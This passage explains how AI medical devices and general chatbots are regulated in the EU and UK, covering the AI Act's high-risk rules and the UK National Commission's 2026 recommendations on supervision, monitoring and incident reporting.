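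The EU's AI Act classes AI devices that need such an assessment as high-risk, which adds requirements for accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Those requirements won't apply to medical devices before August 2027, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the rules for device software. The device rules in Europe probably don't cover a general chatbot whose developer claims no medical purpose, and the same seems true in the United States.

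The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The MHRA, which regulates medicines and devices, had set it up a year earlier, and it gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the Commission recommends that new models start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation as they prove safe in real use. It also recommends continuous monitoring of AI devices and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

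Another recommendation is to let the public search for safety information about a particular AI device, including harmful incidents. This could provide some of the missing data on how often these systems hurt patients, although it would include only errors that somebody recognised and reported. A general chatbot would appear in the records only if regulators treated it as a medical device.

The Commission can only advise, and the government will respond later, according to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The Commission's report also found that pharmacists, doctors and other professionals whom patients are supposed to consult still need clarity about their own responsibilities when they use AI, as Marshall (2026) notes in *Pharmacists must not be trapped by the promise of AI efficiencies*. A pharmacist who photographs a patient's unknown tablet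 and asks a chatbot about it would need to make the same checks as the patient.
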